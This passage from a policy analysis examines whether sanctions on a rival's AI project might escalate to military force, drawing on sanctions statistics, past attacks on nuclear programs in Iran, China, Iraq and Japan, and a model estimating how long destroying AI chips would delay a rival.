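Venteicher compared two percentages to try to decide between the explanations. He reasoned that if sanctions escalate out of control, a large share of sanctions should lead to disputes, and that if states deliberately try sanctions first, a large share of disputes should follow sanctions.

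| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 198 | 441 |
| Militarized disputes | 598 | 317 |
| Sanctions followed by a dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Disputes preceded by sanctions | 10% | 40% |

He concluded that his theory fits the years after the Cold War much better than the years before. However, both percentages measure roughly the same overlap between sanctions and disputes, one as a share of sanctions and the other as a share of disputes. Sanctions became far more common in the 1990s while disputes became less common, and this alone could reverse the comparison, whatever leaders were thinking.

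Venteicher also found that sanctions imposed without a prior threat preceded a dispute 36 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those that followed a threat. He suggests that a government that skips the threat may be more determined, and that a threat gives the two sides another chance to learn each other's intentions. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project might have good reason to skip the threat anyway, since a warning would give the rival time to stockpile chips.

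### The selection problem

Governments impose sanctions in disputes that are already serious, which are also the disputes most likely to end in fighting. Force could therefore often follow sanctions even if sanctions did nothing to cause it.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states. In 100 of them, the two states have a serious dispute and a 20 percent chance of fighting. In the other 900, the chance is 1 percent. One state sanctions the other in 60 of the pairs with serious disputes and in 45 of the other pairs. The table shows how often a researcher who couldn't tell the two kinds of pairs apart would expect to see fighting.

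| True effect of sanctions | Pairs with sanctions | Pairs without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2% |
| Sanctions halve the risk of fighting | 6% | 2% |

In both cases, the researcher would find sanctions associated with a much higher risk of fighting, even though sanctions prevent half the fights in one case. The statistics are therefore compatible with McCormack and Pascoe's theory that sanctions can prevent wars by slowing a rival's rise.

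Studies that look only at imposed sanctions also miss the threats that worked. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so these studies are left with the targets most willing to resist. In the data Venteicher used, 151 of 659 threats succeeded without any sanctions. Strongly committed senders got their way by threat alone 39 percent of the time, so many of the missed cases involve a sender that cared a great deal.

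Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing states with similar trade, military power, alliances and distance from each other. Kim's method also allows for the effect of conflict on sanctions. But neither approach fully accounts for a fear that nobody has measured. If two governments trade equally with a rival but only one expects the rival to dominate it, they may look the same in the data.

Whether sanctions lead to force may not matter much for forecasting what governments will do about AI. A government frightened enough to ban chip sales may also be frightened enough to attack, so an embargo could be a warning sign even if it made an attack less likely. The effect of sanctions matters much more to a government deciding whether to impose an embargo.

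### Attacks on nuclear programs

Disputes over nuclear programs are closer to AI than most of the disputes in these datasets, because attackers want to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It counts the use of force as an attack only if it targeted facilities related to a weapons program and was meant to delay that program.

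Preventive attacks on nuclear programs are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that governments considered and rejected gives researchers more cases and shows where leaders had a motive to attack but held back. But it also makes the data depend on which governments kept records and later opened them.

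Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They found no support for the common view that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States will accept substantial harm to stop a program they see as a serious threat. This supports the escalation hypothesis, although the evidence is again observable signs of danger rather than a direct measure of what leaders thought was at stake.

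One of those signs is violent conflict between the two states. Its coefficient in the statistical model is positive (2.845, standard error 1.006), meaning that conflict makes an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. Fox and colleagues later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This confirms the arithmetic, but the result could still change if researchers included different cases.

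The number of attacks made during wars also matters. A state already at war has less to lose from bombing a nuclear facility, because its enemy is attacking it anyway. This may be one reason fear of retaliation seems to have so little effect. Delaney makes a similar point about attacks on American soil during a war over Taiwan.

### What the public will support

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether they would support military strikes against a fictional country that was about to develop nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not.

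Support for a strike was substantially lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought it less moral to attack one. Their expectations about the costs of a strike and its chance of success explained much less of the difference. Calling the country a democracy did little to change their estimates of the costs, so this result doesn't mean that people ignore costs.

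The results suggest that people who feel more threatened are more willing to support an attack, even when the weapon is the same. An American public that already distrusts China's government might be receptive to claims that a Chinese AI project was dangerous. But participants were answering questions about military strikes on a fictional country. People who supported a strike might have preferred an embargo if they thought it would work, and people who opposed one might have accepted a cyberattack.

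Critics have argued that "democracy" leads respondents to picture a mostly white country, and that race explains the effect. Tomz and Weeks (2025) answer them in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* by writing the effect of democracy as

α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" makes respondents think the country is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes their support for war, and γ is the effect of democracy through everything else. Suppose the word raises the share of respondents who think the country is mostly white by 20 percentage points, and that belief lowers support by 5 points. Race would then account for a drop of only 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

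When respondents described the fictional country in their own words, none of the answers that Tomz and Weeks examined mentioned skin color. In the critics' own experiments, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one. They also remained reluctant to attack a democracy when they knew its racial makeup. Respondents in similar experiments in many other countries have shown the same reluctance.

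This dispute shows a problem that a survey about AI would also face. Respondents who read about "a rival's superintelligence project" might assume that the rival is China, that it has nuclear weapons, or that the AI will escape human control. To learn which of these beliefs affects support for an attack, researchers would have to specify each one and vary it separately.

There seems to be no published poll or survey experiment about attacking or sanctioning a foreign AI project. The closest recent work is on military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six such uses, which differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in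 AI were also more supportive.

Some people who fear AI may therefore want more of it in their own country's armed forces, perhaps because they expect rivals to use it. The survey measured a correlation, so it can't show that fear causes support for military AI. It also doesn't show whether people who fear AI would rather outbuild a rival, sanction it or bomb it.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict data contain almost nothing about sabotage, which many strategists consider the most likely kind of escalation. Militarized disputes involve open threats or military force, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's data end in 2000, years before Stuxnet.

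The sanctions data also differ from the AI case. They mostly concern attempts to change a target's policy, while an embargo on chips can also work by denying the target chips. The senders are often much stronger than their targets. According to Venteicher, the United States was the sender in about 70 percent of the cases in a widely used list of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could follow sanctions with force against many countries at little risk to its own territory. The 2023 study found that sanctions promoted disputes only after the collapse. A rivalry between the United States and China would be more like the Cold War, when leaders had to consider whether a military dispute might turn nuclear.

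A similar caution applies to the evidence on attacks on nuclear programs. The targets were mostly much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could expect to survive any retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation did not deter these attackers. That finding is a reasonable guide to what a great power might do about a dangerous AI project in a small country, but a poor guide to whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centers.

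## Nuclear programs: when states moved from sanctions to attack

Accounts of what leaders believed when they made their decisions are more useful than statistics on past attacks, which don't explain why a government that relied on sanctions one year ordered an air raid the next. The United States and Israel used the full range of tools against Iran, from trade restrictions to open war. American officials studied options for attacking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s but never carried them out. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without using sanctions. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had been putting economic pressure on it.

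### Iran: sanctions and sabotage together

To make a bomb from uranium, a state has to enrich it, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges until the share of uranium-235 rises from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching and had imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010. The United States and the European Union added much harsher measures against Iran's banks and oil sales, and by 2013 Iran's oil exports had fallen by about half.

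The United States turned to sabotage before it knew whether sanctions on Iran would work. According to David Sanger of The New York Times, President George W. Bush approved cyberattacks on Natanz in 2006, the year of the first UN sanctions, and American and Israeli experts developed the attacks together. At this stage, sabotage was partly a substitute for a military strike. Bush wanted an alternative to both an Iranian bomb and another war in the Middle East, and his officials hoped to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz.

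The best-known result was the computer worm Stuxnet. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to get in on something like an infected USB drive. It then looked for the controllers that ran the centrifuges, changed the rotors' speed until the machines failed, and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some experts doubted this because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Much of the damage depended on the engineers not knowing why their machines were breaking, and that secrecy ended when a security company found the worm in 2010.

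Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists, at least three of whom had clear links to the nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim or explain the killings. No government published an estimate of how much they delayed the program. Fereydoun Abbasi, a scientist who survived an attack, later ran Iran's atomic energy organization.

By 2012 Israel's leaders were openly discussing an air attack. Iran was moving centrifuges into Fordow, a plant under a mountain, and Defense Minister Ehud Barak warned that the program would soon enter a "zone of immunity" that Israeli bombs could not reach. This deadline for an attack depended on how quickly Iran moved the program underground, so it would have passed even if Iran had made no progress toward a bomb. But Israel did not attack. The Obama administration and several of Israel's own security chiefs opposed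 an attack, and the new oil sanctions were beginning to hurt Iran's economy.

### The 2015 deal and its collapse

Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to at least a year. The deal also let inspectors see what Iran was doing, which neither sanctions nor sabotage had achieved.

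President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

Sabotage resumed too. An explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and in November gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Israel regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. In April 2021 an attack cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached. Iran might have done so eventually anyway, but the attack gave it an occasion. By 2023 American officials thought Iran's breakout time was less than two weeks. Sanctions and sabotage together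 had not kept the program as small as the deal had.

### The strikes of June 2025

Trump restored "maximum pressure" on Iran when he returned to office in 2025, and he also opened talks. The talks collapsed when Israel attacked Iran, according to OPB's *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (2026). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

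Israel also had an unusually good opportunity to attack. In 2024 it had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran relied on to threaten Israel, and destroyed much of Iran's best air defense equipment. Iran's growing uranium stock and reduced ability to hit back explain the timing better than a rise in the stakes does, because Israeli leaders had been calling an Iranian bomb a threat to their country's existence for decades.

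The United States joined the attack on June 22 and used its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz, which Israel could not have done alone. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed the program by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years.

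The campaign also made the program harder to monitor. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on June 13. The bombing began that day and made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Economic pressure continued after the strikes. Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions took effect again in September. The attack had left the three countries with fewer inspections and with uranium they could not locate, and sanctions were their main remaining way to get Iran to cooperate.

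### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran held three more rounds of talks in early 2026, while Trump sent forces to the region and suggested that a limited strike might make Iran "negotiate a fair deal". *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) quotes the Omani mediator as saying after the third round, on February 26, that an agreement was within reach. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring, and stop accumulating enriched uranium as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further. American officials said Iran was not serious, because it refused an offer of free nuclear fuel and would not discuss its missiles.

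The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said Iran had "rejected every opportunity to renounce their nuclear ambitions", according to AP's *Trump says the U.S. has begun ‘major combat operations in Iran’* (2026). He also said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and would soon have missiles that could reach the United States. Davenport points out that he gave no evidence of rebuilding. Satellite images showed some cleanup at the bombed sites but no sign that Iran had restarted its most sensitive work. A recent Defense Intelligence Agency memo pointed to 2035 as the date for an intercontinental missile, according to Good Morning America's *Months after Operation Midnight Hammer, US strikes Iran* (2026).

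The evidence on the U.S.-Israel attacks fits prevention much better than preemption. DW quotes Trump as saying the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats", the language of preemption, but the Arms Control Association's *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) denied that there was any imminent nuclear threat.

Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The war therefore went well beyond enforcing a nuclear limit, and impatience with the talks can't fully explain it. Coe's point about Iraq, that a state may fight to escape the burden of containing a rival, may apply too. After the 2025 strikes, American leaders still faced the same government and needed sanctions, surveillance and the threat of more bombing to contain it.

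That burden did not end quickly. Iran retaliated faster and on a larger scale than in June 2025 because it saw the war as a threat to its existence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Israel Launch Attacks on Iran as Trump Urges Uprising*. It hit American bases, Israel and energy facilities in the Gulf states. Within four weeks Trump was seeking a deal and announced that Iran had agreed never to have a nuclear weapon, which it had already promised in February, according to Davenport's *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (2026). In July, American analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they thought Tehran better understood the limits of American pressure and its own leverage over the Strait of Hormuz, according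 to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

### What is left of Iran's program

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. But Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on November 19 that Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025 or said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Reuters also found that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

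The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, but it cannot establish how much exists now, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that amount could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Ynet's Hebrew edition reported that American intelligence believed Iran could still reach the large store at Isfahan, and that experts thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

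This stock matters so much because enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Physicists measure the work in separative work units. Turning 60 percent uranium into the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material needed for one bomb takes about 56 units. If an advanced Iranian centrifuge does about 5 units a year, a hidden hall with 170 of them would need

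56 ÷ (170 × 5) = 0.066 years, or about 24 days

Iran operated many thousands of centrifuges before the war, so an attack could destroy nearly all of them and still leave enough to finish enriching uranium for a weapon. Iran would then still have to build the weapon.

Iran's intentions may have changed as well. Western officials now see a greater risk of a secret Iranian weapons effort than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, a second-hand report. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deep site near Natanz. Any decision to bomb it would rest on weaker evidence than the June 2025 decision did, because inspectors have seen so little since.

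| Step | Main reason given | Sanctions at the time | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, to 2010 | Avoid both an Iranian bomb and a war | Increasing | Delay of up to two years, disputed |
| Killings of scientists, 2010–2012 and 2020 | None; Israel did not claim them | Increasing, then at "maximum pressure" | No official estimate |
| Deal of 2015 | Verified limits without a war | Mostly lifted in return | Breakout time of at least a year |
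| US withdrawal, 2018 | Limits would expire and left out missiles | Restored | Iran later enriched more |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Time was running out | Continued, with UN sanctions restored afterwards | Delay of months to two years |
| War from February 2026 | Failed talks, missiles, the nature of the government | In force when it began | No agreed estimate |

### China, 1961–1964: planning an attack and deciding against it

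President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb at least as much as American leaders later feared an Iranian one. An adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how far Kennedy's government went in considering force. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed all this as talk, but the documents describe contingency plans for air attacks, approaches to Moscow and discussions of commando raids.

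The United States had banned nearly all trade with China in 1950, so it had little economic pressure left to add. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed other measures that might force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They also mentioned inducements such as trade and food aid. General Curtis LeMay, who was known for favoring aggressive action, wrote in the covering memo that open military force was "unrealistic". China might break any promise made under attack, and it would probably retaliate. The Chiefs thought that air strikes would work much better with Soviet cooperation, which could lead to a quick Chinese surrender instead of escalation.

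Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. He was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, and he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept the United States doing so. Khrushchev showed no interest. Although he was quarreling with China, he couldn't easily be seen plotting with Americans against another communist state.

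Kennedy then discussed a covert raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to such distant sites without being shot down. He had already approved the failed exile invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and he wanted good reason to expect that a new plan would work.

Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in studies completed in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. He reasoned that China's leaders would remain cautious because American forces could hit China, while China could not hit the United States. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his argument that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected the bomb to bring China prestige and political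 influence, which the United States could counter by reassuring its allies.

In April 1964 Johnson finished a study of the attack itself. Burr and Richelson report its main objections:

- The United States might not have found all the important targets.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground and with better air defenses.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
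- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

Johnson also saw advantages in an attack, since success would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's. He thought a covert operation was the most politically feasible option but preferred to reserve it for a case of open Chinese aggression.

Johnson's doubts about the targets were justified. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was in a plant at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought might never be finished, although it had produced suitable material in January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb intact.

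On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if war broke out for other reasons, and they approached Moscow once more, again without success. China tested its bomb on October 16. American officials continued to watch the program and tried to slow it by keeping advanced technology out of China.

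Burr and Richelson give several reasons for this decision. President Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China, partly because of Vietnam, and he was running for election as the candidate of peace. The Soviet refusal made an attack look more dangerous. At least some officials also thought less was at stake than before. This makes the episode weaker evidence for restraint under high stakes than it first appears, because a government that still found a Chinese bomb intolerable might have attacked. Bundy was attracted to force even after reading the reassuring analysis, and nobody knows what Kennedy would have done had he lived.

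The optimists were right about China's behavior. China did not use its bomb as cover for attacks on its neighbors, and Burr and Richelson suggest the bomb may even have hastened the American opening to China under President Nixon.

### Iraq, 1981: a quick strike with mixed results

Osirak was a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France and was building near Baghdad. Israel had almost no trade with Iraq to cut off, so sanctions were not a real option. According to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israel tried to delay the work through diplomacy while preparing a military plan. In 1979 a bomb damaged reactor parts in a French warehouse, and in 1980 someone murdered an Egyptian scientist who was working on the project. Many people attribute both to Israel.

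Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use its nuclear reactor to make plutonium for bombs to destroy Israel. He expected the reactor to start operating within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election and doubted that his opponent would order the attack. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to start another war.

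People often cite the Osirak raid as proof that a preventive strike can work, but the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program much. A post on Duck of Minerva contrasts his view with the claim that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* gives as one reason that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) summarizes his case: French technicians and international inspectors were on site, and even if Iraq had evaded them, it would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

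Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to reach a more mixed conclusion. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the program was badly run, by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

Whether the raid helped Israel therefore depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. If Saddam would have ordered a bomb anyway, the harder route may have delayed it by several years. If he would have kept drifting without deciding to build one, the raid created the program it was meant to prevent. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that program. Iraq had brought on the war by invading Kuwait, and a government that copied the raid couldn't count on similar luck. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can drive a program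 underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

### Japan, 1941: when the target attacks

Economic pressure can also start a war by frightening the target. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped oil sales. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps.

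Japan's navy had enough oil for perhaps 18 months to two years, so every month of negotiation would leave Japan weaker if the talks failed. In September its leaders agreed to prepare for war and to give diplomacy only until early October, a deadline they later extended. In October the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, complained that the fleet was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Japan planned to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

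Historians disagree about who made the embargo so complete. Jonathan Utley argues that officials such as Dean Acheson escalated a flexible freeze into a total cutoff that President Roosevelt had not intended. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt wanted to restrain Japan, partly to stop it from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was invading from the west.

They also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Some think war was likely anyway and the embargo mainly decided when it came. Japan's leaders had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States on July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze. Japan was unwilling to meet Washington's demand that it leave China, and an enormous American shipbuilding program was about to leave its navy far behind. Others give the embargo more weight because, until then, Japan could still wait. The loss of oil seems necessary to explain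 Japan's deadline, but it doesn't by itself explain why Japan refused the terms on which it could have bought more.

A chip embargo would create somewhat less pressure than the oil embargo on Japan did, because a data center can keep using its chips for years, while a navy burns its oil. The target would still fall behind as newer chips appeared elsewhere. Attacking the supplier would also be less rewarding. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and use them, but an army that captured an advanced chip factory probably couldn't run it without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

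### Comparing the four cases

| | Perceived stakes | Time pressure | Target's power to retaliate | Expected effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Survival, in Israel's view | Months, according to Israel; American intelligence disagreed | Serious, but reduced by 2025 | Delay in 2025; perhaps a new government in 2026 |
| China, 1963–1964 | "Intolerable" to Kennedy, tolerable to some officials | Test expected soon | Taiwan and American bases; possible Soviet help | Four or five years' delay |
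| Iraq, 1981 | Survival, in Israel's view | Reactor due to start within months | Small while it fought Iran | Destruction of one reactor |
| Japan's attack on the United States, 1941 | Empire and status as a great power | Oil for up to two years | Enormous in the long run | Time to seize oil and build defenses |

Some leaders in all four cases thought the stakes were extremely high, so high stakes alone can't explain who attacked. Time pressure doesn't explain it either, because American officials also expected the Chinese test soon. The clearest difference between China and the two Middle Eastern targets is how much damage a wider war would likely have done. Iraq was busy with another enemy, and Iran had lost much of its protection. China was huge, and an attack might have brought in the Soviet Union.

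Japan doesn't fit this pattern. Its leaders attacked a country they knew they could not defeat in a long war, because they had come to believe that waiting would ruin them anyway. Fear of retaliation deters only leaders who find peace bearable, so a country imposing sanctions has a reason to leave its target an acceptable way out. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation rarely deters attacks on nuclear programs fits Japan better than it fits the China case.

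No government in these cases tried sanctions, concluded that they had failed and only then turned to force. The United States began sabotaging Iran's nuclear program when UN sanctions were new, and it attacked twice during talks. Israel had no useful sanctions against Iraq. The United States considered force against China when an embargo was already as effective as it could be, and then went back to trade controls.

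### How far the comparison reaches

In their September 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. At the time, the strikes could still look like a short and fairly contained operation. The Iranian case is good evidence that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but it is now weaker evidence than it was then that force can hold the technology back without a much larger war.

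AI projects also differ from nuclear programs as targets. A large enrichment plant does one main thing, but a data center may train a dangerous model one month and serve hospitals and banks the next. A strike on it would be harder to justify because it would hurt many people uninvolved in the project, possibly including customers in the attacker's own country, though the war of 2026 included attacks on data centers too.

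Iran had three known enrichment plants in operation in June 2025, and bombers could reach all of them in one night. A leading AI power's chips are spread across many sites. If an attacker destroyed a tenth of them, the target would finish a year's computing about six weeks late. Delaying it by a full year would require destroying half. Rebuilding can also be quick. In 2024 xAI got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days, whereas Robert Johnson expected China to need four or five years to recover from an attack on its nuclear facilities.

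In some ways, AI projects are easier to stop than nuclear programs. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in AI Frontiers that huge data centers give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, so AI may not have an equivalent of Fordow soon. Each strike would set the target back for longer if the attacker could also keep it from buying replacement chips, but that would mean combining force with an embargo.

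Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that governments can try to control. In an attack, though, chips are more like centrifuges, which bombs can destroy. The closest thing to Iran's missing uranium is a trained model, whose files its developers can copy to another building before an attack. An attack after training had finished might destroy every chip at the site but leave the developers with a working copy of the model.

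The United States bombed Iran twice, but Lyndon Johnson decided against bombing China, partly because China could retaliate against American allies and bases in Asia. China can now also strike American cities, so a president considering an attack on Chinese data centers would face a far greater danger than Johnson did.

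## Models and tabletop exercises of attacks on AI projects

Past attacks on nuclear programs mostly gained the attacker time, sometimes only a few months. A 2026 model estimates how much time a government could gain by destroying a rival's AI chips. Tabletop exercises, in which people play officials or executives in an imagined crisis, offer some evidence about whether governments would try such an attack.

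### How the strike model works

In the model, an attacker wants to keep either the United States or China from training an AI system above a certain level of ability for as long as possible. The level is a quantity of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half as many calculations doubles effective compute without adding chips. The threshold is set at milestones such as artificial superintelligence (ASI), using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

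The author next forecasts how much physical compute each country will have, taking global growth from a forecast by Romeo Dean and basing each country's share on data from the research group Epoch AI. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the author expects chip imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips to become harder. The model therefore assumes some fairly successful economic pressure before any attack begins.

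Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, since researchers need chips to test ideas and increasingly use AI systems to do the research. Losing chips slows future improvements but can't undo earlier ones, which limits what any attack can achieve. The author expects hardware to multiply compute by at most about a thousand by 2030, and better algorithms to supply the rest of a much larger increase in effective compute.

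Finally, the author works out a second timeline in which an attack has reduced the target's compute. The delay is how much later the target reaches the threshold than in the original timeline. The scenarios vary in how many chips the attacker destroys, whether production of new chips also falls, whether the attacks continue, and how the target reorganizes afterwards.

### Delays of one to five years

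The author roughly estimates that extensive attacks would delay a rival by one to five years. Attacks in the last year before ASI gained at most three years in any scenario. A target determined to continue would eventually succeed.

Destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing chips causes little delay by itself, because most of the chips a future project will use don't exist yet. Interrupting the supply of new chips can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early. By the time anyone has seen a very powerful model, its developer already has most of the chips it needs.

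Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a project needs x times the present stock. If an attack destroys a share f of the stock and construction continues on schedule, the project is late by

log₂(1 + f/x) years

The table compares this with two ways to reduce the supply of new chips. In the first, no chips arrive for a year, and growth then resumes where it left off. In the second, an embargo lets the stock grow by only 50 percent a year because the target can still make or smuggle some chips.

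| Chips needed, relative to present stock | 90% of present chips destroyed | No new chips for a year | Embargo halves the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 6 weeks | 1 year | 2.4 years |
| Twice as many | 6 months | 1 year | 9 months |
| The same number | 11 months | No delay | No delay |

These numbers are invented and ignore algorithmic progress, so they shouldn't be compared with the author's results. But they show that an embargo can delay a project that is far from completion for longer than a large attack on existing chips can, and that it doesn't delay a project that already has what it needs. A government that waits too long loses its best economic option before it loses its military ones, and might then turn to force even if its view of the stakes hasn't changed.

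### Early attacks and weak evidence

In the model, early attacks cause the longest delays, but leaders would then have the least evidence that a rival was close to ASI. The author doubts that any government would take such severe action on so little evidence.

Leaders might reasonably wait anyway. Suppose an early attack would delay a rival by five years, but the rival had only a 10 percent chance of building ASI soon if left alone. A late attack would delay it by two years, and by then the chance would be 80 percent. On average, the early attack would delay a real ASI project by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years, and the late one by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 years. The late attack would also do much less harm to countries that were never going to build ASI.

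Export controls also work best before anyone can be sure they are needed, but a mistaken embargo does far less harm than a mistaken attack.

### How the target reorganizes

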